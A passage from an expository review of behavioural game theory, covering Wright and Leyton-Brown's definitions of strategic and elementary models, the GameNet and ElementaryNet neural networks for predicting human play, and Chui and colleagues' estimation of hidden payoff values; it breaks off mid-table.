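Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore define strategic behaviour by how a rule responds to changes in payoffs, regardless of how the rule is described. Their definitions apply to behavioural models, which are functions that give a probability distribution over one player's actions for every possible game. In the 2020 version of their paper, they call a behavioural model strategic if it is both other responsive and dominance responsive.

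A model is other responsive if it behaves differently in at least one pair of games that differ only in the other players' payoffs.

Dominance responsiveness concerns the player's own payoffs. A dominance-responsive model predicts different behaviour in two games with the same actions whenever an action is dominant for her in one game but always gives her a lower payoff than some alternative in the other. It need not predict that she chooses the dominant action.

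Wright and Leyton-Brown deliberately set these requirements low, so that any model that fails one is clearly non-strategic. Nash equilibrium, QRE and the level-k models at level 2 and above meet both. The row-average rule is not other responsive, because changing the opponent's payoffs does not affect the player's own row averages. A level-1 player who expects random play follows this rule, so she is non-strategic, as Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta had classed her.

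Level 1 becomes strategic if level-0 players follow maxmax. In the game above, a maxmax opponent picks L for a chance of getting 8, and a level-1 player replies with T. If that payoff falls to 5, he picks R for a chance of getting 7, and she replies with M. Her choice changes even though her own payoffs stay the same, so it depends on his payoffs.

### Elementary models

A strategic player needs two numbers for each outcome. She uses her own payoff to decide what she wants and the other player's payoff to predict what he will do. Wright and Leyton-Brown define a class of models, which they call elementary, that have only one number to work with. With *x* for the player's own payoff and *y* for the other player's, an elementary model works in two steps:

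1. A function φ turns the payoffs (x, y) of each outcome into a single number, called its potential.
2. A response function *h* turns the table of potentials into choice probabilities.

The same φ applies to every outcome, while *h* can be any function. (This "potential" is different from the potential component in Candogan and colleagues' decomposition.) Six rules that researchers have proposed for level-0 players fit this form. The last column gives each rule's choice in the game above.

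| Rule | Potential | What the response function picks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row average** | x | Row with the highest average | M |
| **Maxmax** | x | Row with the highest maximum | T |
| **Maxmin** | x | Row with the highest minimum | B |
| **Minimax regret** | x | Row with the smallest possible regret | M |
| **Maximum welfare** | x + y | Row containing the highest total | M |
| **Fairness** | Gap between x and y | Row containing the smallest gap | M |

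A row's regret in a column is how far its payoff falls below the highest payoff in that column. M's largest regret is 3, and the largest regret of each other row is 5.

Limiting the model to one number would not restrict it if φ could encode both payoffs in that number. For example, interleaving the digits of 12.5 and 34.7 gives 1324.57, from which *h* could recover both. The 2020 version excludes this with a "no smuggling" condition, which requires that either φ depends on one player's payoff alone or each player's payoff can differ between two outcomes with the same potential. The total x + y meets the condition, because payoffs of 5 and 2 have the same total as payoffs of 4 and 3.

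### Why no elementary model is strategic

Suppose first that φ depends on both payoffs. By the no-smuggling condition, there are two payoff pairs, *a* and *b*, that have the same potential, but the player's own payoff is higher in *a*. Wright and Leyton-Brown use these pairs to build two games.

| | First game: L | First game: R | Second game: L | Second game: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | a | a | b | b |
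| **D** | b | b | a | a |

U is the dominant action in the first game and a dominated action in the second, so a dominance-responsive model must behave differently in the two games. But φ replaces all eight entries with the same number, so the response function *h* gets the same table in both games and returns the same probabilities. The model is therefore not dominance responsive.

If φ depends only on the other player's payoff, the same argument works with two pairs that differ only in her own payoff. If φ depends only on her own payoff, no such pairs exist, but then changes in the other player's payoffs cannot affect the model's behaviour, so it is not other responsive. An elementary model therefore lacks at least one of the two properties.

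The converse holds for dominance-responsive models. If such a model is not strategic, its predictions cannot depend on the other players' payoffs. The model is therefore elementary, because we can use the player's own payoff as the potential and define *h* as the map from those payoffs to the model's prediction.

An elementary model can still be sophisticated, because *h* can carry out any calculation that needs only one number per outcome. In a zero-sum game, for instance, a player's equilibrium strategy can be computed from her own payoffs, because they determine the other player's. Wright and Leyton-Brown still call a model that does this non-strategic, since it would treat every game as zero-sum. They also note that many no-regret learning rules for repeated games need only the player's own payoffs.

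### Mixtures and the revised definitions

A player may switch between rules, and people in a population may follow different ones. Suppose a player follows maxmax with probability 0.9 and the maximum-welfare rule with probability 0.1. Both rules are elementary, but their mixture is not. Because the mixture depends on both players' payoffs, any permitted potential must fail to capture some differences in her own payoff, and the maxmax choice can depend on exactly those differences.

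The 2020 version argues that combinations of elementary models are non-strategic as long as their potentials do not together reveal both payoffs. It calls this condition benign and says that all linear potentials meet it. But the potentials in this mixture, x and x + y, are linear and together reveal both payoffs.

The mixture has both properties of a strategic model. It is other responsive, because a change in the other player's payoffs can change which outcome has the highest total. It is dominance responsive, because it chooses a dominant action with probability at least 0.9 and a dominated one with probability at most 0.1. A player who uses a weighted coin to pick between two non-strategic rules is therefore strategic by the 2020 definition.

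In the 2022 version, Wright and Leyton-Brown avoid this result by replacing dominance responsiveness with domination aversion. A model has this property if the probability of any action can be brought as close to zero as desired by making another action give the player a large enough extra payoff, whatever the others do. The mixture does not have this property. If U gives (*z*, 0) and D gives (0, *z* + 1), D has the higher total however large *z* is, so the player still chooses D with probability 0.1.

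Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that the same happens with every mixture of elementary models. If the mixture is other responsive, at least one of its parts must be too. They choose *a* and *b* so that this part cannot distinguish the two games in the proof above. The part then gives the dominated action a probability of at least one half in one of the games. If the part has a weight of 0.1, the mixture gives that action a probability of at least 0.05, however bad it is for the player. The result also holds for mixtures that leave out, in each game, any rule that gives all actions the same probability.

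They explain that the new condition excludes pathological behaviour, such as seeking low payoffs or favouring particular numbers. For example, a player might predict her opponent's choice correctly and then make a logit response with a negative precision, so that she favours the actions with the lowest payoffs for her. Her behaviour satisfies the 2020 definition, which requires only that it change when a dominant action becomes a dominated one.

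The 2022 version also strengthens the condition that prevents φ from encoding several payoffs in one number. If φ depends on more than one payoff, then every potential must now be compatible with arbitrarily distant values of each player's payoff. The old condition required only that some outcomes with different payoffs have the same potential, so it allowed a φ that rounds both payoffs to the nearest dollar and combines the results into one number. A player who used this φ could predict her opponent's choice and best respond almost perfectly, but she would count as non-strategic because she could not distinguish $5.10 from $5.30.

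The two versions therefore classify some models differently.

| Behavioural model | 2020 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| **Maxmax with probability 0.9, maximum welfare with 0.1** | Strategic | Non-strategic |
| **Predicts the opponent, then favours low payoffs for herself** | Strategic | Non-strategic |
| **Rounds payoffs to the nearest dollar, predicts the opponent and best responds** | Non-strategic | Strategic |

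The two categories in the 2022 version are "weakly strategic" and "strongly nonstrategic". A player can be weakly strategic without predicting anything. Suppose she first checks whether any of her actions are dominated. If some are, she picks at random among the rest, and otherwise she follows the maximum-welfare rule. She is weakly strategic because she avoids dominated actions and responds to the other player's payoffs whenever the welfare rule applies. She is applying elementary models in order until one gives a usable answer, but Wright and Leyton-Brown show that no finite sequence of this kind can reproduce a quantal best response to a domination-averse opponent in every game.

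### An altruist who predicts her opponent

The definitions can also classify a player as non-strategic even though she reasons about her opponent. An example is an altruist who wants to maximise the total of both players' payoffs, expects a selfish level-1 opponent, and best responds to that prediction.

In the three-by-three game, she expects her opponent to choose C, where the totals for T, M and B are 5, 8 and 9, so she picks B. If his payoff when she plays T and he plays R rises from 3 to 6, R becomes the column with his highest average, and she expects him to choose it. The totals in R are 8, 14 and 7, so she switches to M. The change affects only an outcome of T, which she plays neither before nor after, so she switches because her prediction changed.

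Now give her the two games from the proof, with (1, 0) as *a* and (0, 1) as *b*.

| | First game, whatever he does | Second game, whatever he does |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **D** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The payoffs in every outcome total 1, so she is indifferent in both games. If she breaks ties the same way in both, she behaves identically. But in terms of her own payoff, U is dominant in the first game and dominated in the second, so she is not dominance responsive and counts as non-strategic. She is also non-strategic under the 2022 definition, because replacing each 1 with an arbitrarily large number leaves her indifferent.

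Her model is not elementary either. She needs the total payoff of each outcome to know what she wants and the other player's payoff to predict what he will do, and no permitted potential provides both. This does not contradict the theorem, which equates "strategic" with "not elementary" only for dominance-responsive models. If she expected the other player to be an altruist too, her model would be elementary, because totals would be enough for both purposes however many steps of reasoning she took.

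Whether she is labelled strategic depends on which numbers the analyst enters as payoffs. If the table lists her utility instead of her money, (1, 0) stays the same and (0, 1) becomes (1, 1), because she values both outcomes at 1. Neither action is then dominant in either game. With payoffs measured this way across all games, she responds both to dominance and to the other player's payoffs, so she is labelled strategic, although her choices are the same.

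Wright and Leyton-Brown state their definitions in terms of utilities, so on a strict reading the definitions classify her correctly. The problem arises when a researcher applies them to an experiment using money payoffs in place of utilities, usually because only the money payoffs are known. The problem may be common, since about a third of the subjects in Healy's prisoner's dilemma reported utilities inconsistent with caring only about their own money.

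A third definition, which *ElementaryNet* uses for neural networks that predict play, does not help. Under this definition, a model is non-strategic if it cannot be a quantal best response to any model of the opponent that meets a mild condition: if one of the opponent's actions dominates his others by a large enough margin, it must be his most likely choice. A quantal best response calculated from money would favour U in the first game whatever the altruist expected her opponent to do, but she is indifferent between the two actions.

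### What a finite set of games can show

The theorem is about rules that apply to every possible game. An experiment contains a finite number of games, and an elementary model can match any behaviour in those games.

To see why, take the potential x + θy, where θ is not zero. Both versions of the paper allow it, because it is linear and depends on both payoffs. Two different payoff pairs, (x, y) and (x′, y′), have the same potential only if

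θ = (x − x′) / (y′ − y)

If *y* and *y′* are equal, no value of θ gives the two pairs the same potential. So if K different payoff pairs appear in the experiment, at most K(K − 1)/2 values of θ give any two of them the same potential. For any other value, each potential identifies its payoff pair, so the potentials determine the games, and a response function can match whatever probabilities the subjects' choices showed.

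The three-by-three game makes this easy to see. Every payoff is a single digit, so with θ = 0.1 the potentials are as follows.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 9.1 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| **M** | 7.0 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| **B** | 4.8 | 5.4 | 4.3 |

The row player's payoff appears before the decimal point and the column player's after it. A response function can recover both, compute that a level-1 opponent would choose C, and return B, as a level-2 player would. The ban on smuggling allows this potential because payoffs of 7 and 3 give the same value, 7.3, as payoffs of 6 and 13. But no payoff in this game is as high as 13, so both players' payoffs can be recovered from the potential here.

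If θ = √2, one elementary model could match a level-2 player, or any other, in every game with payoffs in whole cents, which includes any game an experimenter could pay for in cash. In these games, two different payoff pairs could have the same potential only if √2 were a ratio of two whole numbers, which it is not. With this potential, the two games in the proof need payoffs such as (√2, 0) and (0, 1).

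Observed choices can still establish one of the two properties, other responsiveness. A player shows it by behaving differently in two games that differ only in the other player's payoffs. Domination aversion is harder to test because it concerns how a player behaves when one action becomes better by a large enough margin, and that margin may be larger than any in the experiment. A subject who chose dominated actions in 40 games might avoid them if they were worse by a larger margin. Under the 2022 definition, any finite set of choices could therefore come from either a strategic model or an elementary one.

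To learn more from the data, a researcher has to restrict the response function *h* or test it on new games. In the table of potentials, changing the other player's payoff by 1 moves a potential by only 0.1, but it may reverse that player's choice and with it a level-2 player's reply. To reproduce the level-2 player's behaviour, *h* has to react sharply to small differences in potential. Requiring *h* to change gradually or to have few parameters would exclude many functions that do this, as would a fixed list of possible rules like Kline's.

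A test on new games is informative only if the researcher fixes both φ and *h* before seeing the new choices. Otherwise, a new value of θ and a new response function could fit those choices too.

A non-strategic rule can reproduce strategic behaviour without being contrived. In Goeree and Holt's matching pennies experiment, column players seemed to predict how row players would respond to a change in the row players' own payment. A column player who predicts nothing, but prefers the column with the smaller average gap between the two players' payments, would favour the same columns.

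| Row player's payment when both choose 0 | Average gap if she chooses 0 | Average gap if she chooses 1 | Share of column players choosing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **80 cents** | 40 | 40 | 0.52 |
| **320 cents** | 160 | 40 | 0.84 |
| **44 cents** | 22 | 40 | 0.20 |

This rule is elementary, with the gap as its potential. It correctly predicts the direction of every change but predicts the size less well. The difference between the average gaps is 120 cents in the second version and 18 cents in the third, yet behaviour moved almost equally far from an even split in both. A logit response to the average gaps with a single precision would not fit this, but another response function could.

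A fourth version, in which the row player gets nothing when both choose 0, would distinguish the two explanations. The gap for that outcome would be 40 cents, as in the 80-cent version, so the gap rule would again predict an even split. But action 1 would now pay the row player more whatever the column player did. A column player who noticed this would expect him to choose 1 and so choose 0 herself. Like the proof, the test works because payments of 80 and 40 cents have the same potential as payments of 0 and 40 cents but give the row player different incentives.

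## Neural networks that learn strategic and non-strategic behaviour together

An elementary model is informative only if a researcher restricts its response function or tests it on new games. Researchers who train neural networks to predict play do both, by limiting the network's size and testing it on games it wasn't trained on.

Researchers also want to use the fitted network to learn about people, such as how many players reason about their opponents. This is possible only if the part of the network that models non-strategic players cannot also reproduce strategic behaviour.

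### From hand-written rules to GameNet

*Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* gives a simple objection to the usual assumption that level-0 players choose uniformly at random. If an action is dominated and always gives every player a very low payoff, even a thoughtless player would avoid it, and no other player would expect her to choose it as often as her other actions.

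The paper replaces uniform play with a weighted combination of simple features of each action, such as its lowest payoff or the highest total it could give both players. A feature cannot depend on a belief about how other players will pursue their own utility. The recommended version has four weights to estimate. It improved the predictions of every iterative model in the study, although the search for good features had used only one of those models.

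In 2016, Jason Hartford, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown replaced the hand-written features with a neural network called GameNet. The lower feature layers take both players' payoff tables and return choice probabilities for level-0 players. The upper action response layers add the reasoning steps from level 1 upwards. Training adjusts both sets of layers together to fit the predictions to the observed choice frequencies.

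The feature layers treat all actions alike, so if two rows of the payoff table swap places, their predicted probabilities swap too. This symmetry lets the network learn from fewer examples and handle games of any size, but it does not stop the level-0 part from predicting what the opponent will do.

GameNet predicted play much better than a cognitive hierarchy with uniform level-0 players. But it did best with every player at level 0 and no reasoning layers. One explanation is that people do not reason in steps. Another is that the feature layers had already learned to model strategic reasoning, in which case GameNet's level 0 was itself strategic.

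### How the level-0 network can predict an opponent

*ElementaryNet* proves that GameNet's feature layers can represent strategic reasoning. With suitable weights, they compute a quantal best response to an opponent who follows maxmax, which means choosing the action that offers one's own highest possible payoff.

Every unit in the feature layers is a table with the same shape as the game. A layer can take a weighted sum of these tables, add a constant, and replace each entry with the highest number in its row or column. It then sets negative entries to zero. After the last layer, the network adds up each row and applies the logit formula to the sums.

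The following game is small enough to trace by hand.

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays U** | 6, 2 | 1, 5 |
| **Row plays D** | 4, 8 | 3, 7 |

The construction requires the highest possible payoff, here 8, and the smallest difference between payoffs, here 1. It then predicts the row player's choice as follows.

1. Replace each of the column player's payoffs with the highest one in its column. This gives 8 for L and 7 for R.
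2. Find the higher of these two numbers, which is 8.
3. Subtract the result of step 2 from each number in step 1, divide by the smallest difference, add 1, and change negative numbers to zero. L gets 8 − 8 + 1 = 1 and R gets 7 − 8 + 1 = 0, so a 1 now marks the column that a maxmax opponent would choose.
4. Add 8 times this mark to the row player's own payoffs, subtract 8, and change negative numbers to zero. Her payoffs of 6 and 4 in column L survive, and those in column R become zero.
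5. Add up each row to get 6 for U and 4 for D. The logit formula with a precision of 1 then gives U a probability of 0.88.

Swapping the column player's two payoffs in the bottom row gives him 7 from L and 8 from R and leaves the row player's payoffs unchanged.

| | Original: L | Original: R | Altered: L | Altered: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **His highest payoff in the column** | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
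| **Mark after step 3** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Row U after step 4** | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Row D after step 4** | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The row sums are now 1 and 3, so the probability of U falls from 0.88 to 0.12. This is how a level-1 player with a precision of 1 would respond to a maxmax opponent.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The construction also uses three hidden layers, whereas the best GameNet models in the later experiments had only one. A single layer can do some of the same work, however. If each entry is

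own payoff + 8 × (his highest payoff in that column) − 64

with negative numbers changed to zero, the result for both versions of the game is the same as after step 4. The formula is less reliable in games where his highest payoff is not 8, because a single layer cannot compare his columns with each other. It still gives more weight to her payoffs in columns where he could earn a lot, which is a crude prediction of his choice. To find out whether a trained GameNet predicts opponents in this way, a researcher could change only the other player's payoffs and see how its level-0 output responds.

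### How ElementaryNet separates the two kinds of behaviour

GameNet's feature layers become strategic at step 4, which combines a prediction based on his payoffs with a separate table of hers. ElementaryNet makes this step impossible by reducing each outcome to a single number before any other calculation. With *x* for the player's own payoff and *y* for the other player's, this number is the potential

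φ(x, y) = θx · x + θy · y

where θx and θy are weights that training can adjust. A response network similar to GameNet's feature layers then turns the table of potentials into choice probabilities. ElementaryNet can include several potentials, each with its own response network *h*, and its prediction is their weighted average

f(G) = w₁ · h₁(φ₁) + w₂ · h₂(φ₂) + …

where the *w* are probabilities that add up to one. The response networks do not exchange information. One of them might use her payoffs and another his, but they only meet when ElementaryNet averages their finished predictions.

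The earlier game shows that a response network can't capture a player's reaction to a payoff change that leaves the potentials the same. If θx and θy are both 1, the potentials are 8 and 6 in the top row and 12 and 10 in the bottom row. Suppose the payoffs from D and L change from 4 for the row player and 8 for the column player to 6 each. The total is still 12, so the network receives the same table and must return the same probabilities. But the column player's highest payoff in L is now 6, below the 7 he could get in R. A row player who expects him to follow maxmax would therefore switch from choosing U with probability 0.88 to choosing D with probability 0.88.

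Other weights change only the rate at which the two players' payoffs must trade off against each other to keep the potentials the same. If one weight is zero, the response network receives no information about that player's payoffs. Wright and Leyton-Brown's theorem on mixtures of elementary models extends the result to the weighted average, so ElementaryNet cannot reproduce a quantal best response to an opponent who reliably favours clearly dominant actions.

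In a finite set of games, a response network could still recover both payoffs by reacting sharply to tiny differences between potentials. Training penalises large weights, which discourages this but does not rule it out.

One version of ElementaryNet learns its potentials from the data. Another uses these four fixed ones.

| Potential | Formula | Level-0 rules that could use it |
|---|---|---|
| **Own payoff** | x | Maxmax, maxmin, highest average |
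| **Other's payoff** | y | Helping or harming the other player |
| **Sum** | x + y | Maximum welfare |
| **Difference** | x − y | Fairness, or finishing as far ahead as possible |

The last row shows why a potential alone does not reveal a motive. The response network might give more weight to differences close to zero or to differences as large as possible, which are nearly opposite aims. It can also multiply a potential by any constant or reverse its sign, so at most the ratio of θy to θx is meaningful.

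### Predicting play in new games

The experiments used 26,553 observed choices in 366 games, drawn from twelve earlier studies. The researchers randomly assigned 60 per cent of the games to training, 20 per cent to choosing between settings and 20 per cent to final scoring. They trained up to 36 versions of each model, kept the one that did best on the games for choosing settings, and scored it on the final 20 per cent. They repeated this for 50 random divisions of the games.

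The score is the sum, over actions, of the squared differences between predicted and observed frequencies. For example, predicting 70 and 30 per cent when the observed frequencies are 60 and 40 per cent gives a score of 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. Because some games are much harder to predict than others, the researchers compared models on the same division of the data and averaged the differences in score.

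The reasoning part in most of these models is a quantal cognitive hierarchy with a Poisson distribution of levels.

| Level-0 model | Reasoning above level 0 | Error on new games |
|---|---|---|
| **One learned potential** | Yes | Indistinguishable from the best GameNet model |
| **Four fixed potentials** | Yes | Worse than one learned potential, much better than own payoff only |
| **Own payoff only** | Yes | Much worse than one learned potential, closer to uniform play |
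| **Uniform play** | Yes | Much worse than the best GameNet model |
| **Learned potential** | No | Worse than uniform play with reasoning |

The first row shows that removing the level-0 network's strategic ability did not measurably reduce accuracy once the model had a separate reasoning part. The last row suggests an answer to the GameNet puzzle. A model whose level-0 network cannot express strategic behaviour needed the reasoning layers, even though GameNet did not, so people do seem to respond to their predictions of each other's behaviour.

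*ElementaryNet* goes further and concludes that iterative reasoning far outperforms any non-strategic model. The comparison supports a narrower claim because it covers only networks with learned potentials and one to three hidden layers. It does not include the four fixed potentials without reasoning, let alone every elementary rule. The 50 divisions also reuse the same 366 games, so they are not independent experiments, and the reported intervals may understate how much the results would vary with other games.

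The poor result without reasoning is surprising in one respect, because a small ElementaryNet can match much of the uniform model without any reasoning layers. Uniform play is elementary, and so is a logit response to row averages, which is what a level-1 player does if level 0 is uniform. A small ElementaryNet can approximate a mixture of the two. Either much of the uniform model's accuracy comes from level 2 and above, or the networks failed to learn a simple rule that they could approximate.

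### What the fitted levels show about depth

To see how many steps of reasoning the data require, the researchers replaced the Poisson distribution with unrestricted shares of players at each level, up to level 1, 2 or 3. The versions that stopped at level 1 and level 3 predicted as well as the Poisson version, and the one that stopped at level 2 did slightly worse.

This last difference is unlikely to reflect how people reason. A model with levels up to 2 is the same as the model that stops at level 1 when the share of level 2 is zero, and the model that stops at level 3 includes the level-2 model in the same way. Even if people took exactly one or exactly three steps, the level-2 model should therefore have done at least as well as the level-1 model, apart from errors in training. The results support including some players who respond to level 0, but give no reason to prefer one step to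 three.

The structure of a cognitive hierarchy helps to explain why. Suppose 70 per cent of players are at level 0 and 25 per cent at level 1. A level-2 player then believes that 74 per cent of her opponents are at level 0. If level-0 opponents choose L with probability 0.8 and level-1 opponents with probability 0.2, she expects L with probability 0.64, while a level-1 player expects it with probability 0.8. Both players will favour any row that is best under both beliefs, so their choices are hard to tell apart. If the shares were instead 33 and 37 per cent, the level-2 player would expect L with probability 0.48.

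The fitted share of players at each level depends heavily on how the model allows level-0 players to behave. Every version that combined ElementaryNet with reasoning placed over 70 per cent of players at level 0, compared with 33 per cent for the model with uniform level-0 play. Earlier work with hand-written level-0 rules found a similar rise, from 30 to 60 per cent.

In a Poisson distribution, the share at level 0 determines the shares at all other levels. If the level-0 share with a learned potential is exactly 70 per cent, the two models imply the following populations.

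| | Uniform level 0 | Learned level 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 0** | 33% | 70% |
| **Level 1** | 37% | 25% |
| **Level 2 and above** | 30% | 5% |

One would conclude from the first column that nearly a third of people reason at least two steps ahead, and from the second that hardly anyone does. Part of this difference arises because the Poisson formula cannot combine a large level-0 group with a large level-2 group.

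*ElementaryNet* interprets the higher level-0 share as a sign that most subjects use fairly rich non-strategic rules, which the uniform model can only represent as imperfect strategic behaviour. But by Wright and Leyton-Brown's definition, both models classify about 30 per cent of players as strategic. Level-1 players in the uniform model respond to their own row averages, so the definition counts them as non-strategic. Adding them to level 0 gives 70 per cent, the same as in the second column.

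Counting players who choose the row with the highest average payoff as level 0 instead of level 1 could explain the whole rise in the level-0 share, but not the better predictions. Row averages depend only on a player's own payoffs, so a level-0 network limited to own payoffs could also capture this behaviour. That network predicted much worse than one with a learned potential, so the improvement must involve the other player's payoffs.

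### Non-strategic rules or concern for the other player

*ElementaryNet* takes the poor performance of the own-payoff network as evidence of non-strategic behaviour that depends on the opponent's payoffs. A player who looks for a fair outcome without predicting what her opponent will do would behave this way, but a strategic player who cares about what her opponent earns might too.

Dividing the learned potential by θx gives the altruist's utility, own payoff + θ × other's payoff, with θ = θy/θx. *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (Levine, 1998) used a linear utility of this kind for strategic players. The same estimated ratio could therefore describe either a level-0 rule of thumb or a strategic player's preferences.

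In ElementaryNet's experiments, only level-0 players can care about the other player's payoff. Higher-level players use that player's payoffs to predict his choice, but choose according to their own. Suppose U gives the row player 5 and the column player 0, while D gives them 4 and 6, whatever the column player does. An altruist with a θ of 0.5 values U at 5 and D at 7, so she prefers D, but every higher-level player in the model favours U. If most people choose D, the model can fit this only with level-0 players, even if those people would all predict their opponents well in a game where prediction mattered.

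Altruists who reason strategically could therefore inflate both the estimated share of level-0 players and the apparent value of a richer level-0 rule. The utilities that Healy's subjects stated suggest that such altruists may not be rare.

The comparisons don't rule out this explanation, because none of them lets the reasoning players care about the other player's payoff. The original GameNet's action response layers could have allowed this, since they let players respond to transformed payoffs. But the new experiments paired GameNet's feature layers with the same reasoning part as ElementaryNet.

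A researcher could test the explanation by letting the reasoning players maximise x + θy while level 0 still uses only own payoffs. If this version predicted as well as the learned potential, non-strategic rules that use the opponent's payoffs would be unnecessary. If it still did much worse, social preferences of this linear form would not be a sufficient explanation.

Even this test would not distinguish an altruist who expects her opponent to choose at random from a non-strategic player who picks the row with the highest average of x + θy, because the two behave identically in every game. The test can only detect altruists whose predictions respond to the opponent's incentives.

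The four fixed potentials did worse than a single learned potential, and this result also has more than one possible explanation. *ElementaryNet* suggests that better level-0 rules might use more nuanced combinations of payoffs than welfare and fairness. But the version with four potentials has four response networks to train, so it may have done worse because it overfitted the roughly 220 training games. A single potential fixed at a ratio chosen in advance would be a cleaner comparison.

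### Letting precision depend on the game

A network can also model how well people respond instead of what level-0 players do. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues collected over 90,000 choices in more than 2,400 computer-generated games, more than six times as many games as in ElementaryNet's data. A flexible neural network predicted these choices better than the leading behavioural theories.

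To find out what the theories had missed, they used a neural network to set the parameters of a quantal response model separately for each game. They concluded that people's ability to respond optimally and to reason about others depends strongly on the game, particularly on how complex it is.

It is plausible that people make more mistakes in complicated games, but a precision that varies with the payoffs can also compensate for errors in the assumed utility. Suppose a player has a constant precision of 1 and a θ of 0.5, and an analyst assumes that she cares only about her own payoff. In the two games below, choosing action 1 instead of action 0 has the same effect on payoffs whatever the other player does.

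| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| **Her own gain from action 1** | 2 | 2 |
| **The other player's gain** | −2 | 2 |
| **Her gain in utility** | 1 | 3 |
| **Probability that she chooses action 1** | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| **Precision the analyst infers** | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The player weighs her options equally well in both games, but the analyst would find her three times as precise when interests agree and might wrongly conclude that conflict makes a game harder to think about. Comparing games of different complexity but similar conflict would help to separate the two explanations, as would measures other than choices, such as decision time.

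A varying precision also makes it harder to estimate how many players are at level 0. Suppose 70 per cent of people choose the better of two actions. They could all be quantal best responders whose precision times the utility difference is 0.85, or 60 per cent could be choosing at random while the rest always pick the better action.

Tripling the payoffs would distinguish these explanations if the precision and players' beliefs stayed the same. The share choosing the better action would rise to 93 per cent under the first explanation and stay at 70 per cent under the second. But if the network can divide the precision by three, the first explanation also fits a share of 70 per cent. *ElementaryNet* proposes combining its level-0 model with Zhu and colleagues' approach. The combination might predict very well, but its level shares would be harder to interpret unless the researcher limited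 how the precision could change between games.

### Measuring how much a model rules out

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* (2020), proposed a measure called restrictiveness, which resembles Haile and colleagues' idea of simulating what a model can produce. The analyst generates random behaviour that satisfies some basic requirements, fits the model to it, and calculates

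restrictiveness = average error of the fitted model / average error of a simple baseline

A value of 0 means the model can fit any behaviour the analyst generates, and a value of 1 means it fits random behaviour no better than the baseline. If a model with a value near 1 also fits real choices well, its assumptions probably capture something about people.

In a simple example, there are N games with two actions each, and the better action has the same known advantage in expected utility in every game. The analyst sets how often the better action is chosen in each game by drawing a frequency at random between 0 and 1, and the baseline always predicts 0.5. A logit model whose precision may vary between games can match any frequency above 0.5, but its best prediction for a lower frequency is 0.5, the same as the baseline's.

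With a separate precision for each game, the model fits half of the random frequencies perfectly and the other half no better than the baseline. Its restrictiveness, measured with squared errors, is therefore 0.5 however many games there are. With one precision for all games, it is

1 − 1/(2N)

which equals 0.5 for a single game but 0.95 for ten. A network that sets the precision falls between these two extremes, because it has to give similar games similar values.

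With an unrestricted response function, ElementaryNet would have a restrictiveness of 0 in any finite set of games. The small networks in the experiments are more restrictive, but the tests on new games do not measure by how much. These tests do show that ElementaryNet learned some regularity in how people play, because a network that had only memorised the training games would fail on new ones. But a flexible enough network could also learn the regularities of people who reason in some other way, and its level-0 share would then describe how the network fits their play rather than how they reason.

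A researcher could check that share more directly with simulated players. They could generate choices from a population in which, say, 30 per cent of players are at level 0 and the rest are altruists who predict their opponents' choices, then train ElementaryNet on those data. If the fitted level-0 share were near 70 per cent, the similar figure for real subjects would be no evidence that most of them ignore what their opponents will do.

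## How the assumed model of behaviour changes the estimated payoffs

A researcher who simulates players knows their true payoffs, so she can check her estimates against them. Chui and colleagues found a way to check estimates with real people. In their main experiment, 185 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk each played 24 three-by-three games in random order, against the choices of the previous participant. The payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 100, and each point earned 2 cents.

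Afterwards, the researchers rewrote every payoff in the form

payoff = value × units + payment

as if players had received some units of a good along with some money. If the value is 5, for example, a payoff of 60 could become 8 units and a payment of 20. The researchers drew the number of units at random for each payoff and set the payment, which could be negative, to make up the difference.

An analyst sees the units, the payments and the choices, but not the value. If she assumes a value of 10 instead of 5, the same outcome appears to be worth 100 instead of 60, so the players appear to have faced a different game. She estimates the value and the behavioural parameters jointly, choosing the combination that makes the observed choices most probable.

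Participants saw only the original payoffs, so errors in multiplying units by value could not affect their choices. The researchers could also reuse the same choices with other hidden values. They tried 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80, with 25 random rewritings for each.

### Why the payments matter

Suppose one action gives a player Δx more units and Δp more money than another, on average over what she expects the other player to do. Her log-odds of choosing it are then

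λ · (value · Δx + Δp)

Without payments, the analyst could identify only the product of λ and the value. Payments add a second term that depends on λ alone.

For example, suppose her log-odds of choosing an action are 0.5 when it gives 2 more units and 5 less money than the alternative, and 1 when it gives 1 more unit and 5 more money. Only a value of 5 per unit and a λ of 0.1 fit both.

When Chui and colleagues left out the payments, some estimates were wrong by a factor of about ten. The model that did best with payments gave 54 for a true value of 5, and QRE gave 2 for a true value of 20. Some confidence intervals were very narrow, such as 11.53 to 11.55 for a true value of 10. The data cannot determine the value in this case, so such an interval probably reflects where the computer's search stopped.

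Payments identify the value, but the estimate can still be imprecise. Chui (2023), in *Estimating the Preferences of Imperfectly Rational Agents*, solves the formula for the value when λ is known:

value = (log-odds / λ − Δp) / Δx

An error in the log-odds therefore changes the estimated value less when the actions differ by more units. If λ is 0.1, an error of 0.2 changes the estimate by 2 when Δx is 1, but by only 0.2 when Δx is 10.

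### How far the estimates miss

Chui and colleagues combined several models of strategic players with different assumptions about non-strategic players. Their "rich" non-strategic rule is a weighted mixture of five simple rules. Four are logit responses, each to a different feature of an action: its highest payoff, its lowest payoff, the largest total it could give both players, or the fairest outcome it could lead to. The fifth plays every action with equal probability.

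The table shows the average error as a multiple of the true amount, so 0.06 means 6 per cent. For the welfare columns, the researchers estimated each model on half of the games and used it to predict participants' average payoff in the other half.

| Strategic players | Non-strategic players | Value error, true value 5 | Value error, true value 80 | Welfare error, true value 5 | Welfare error, true value 80 |
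|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | None | 10.41 | 0.20 | 16.81 | 0.30 |
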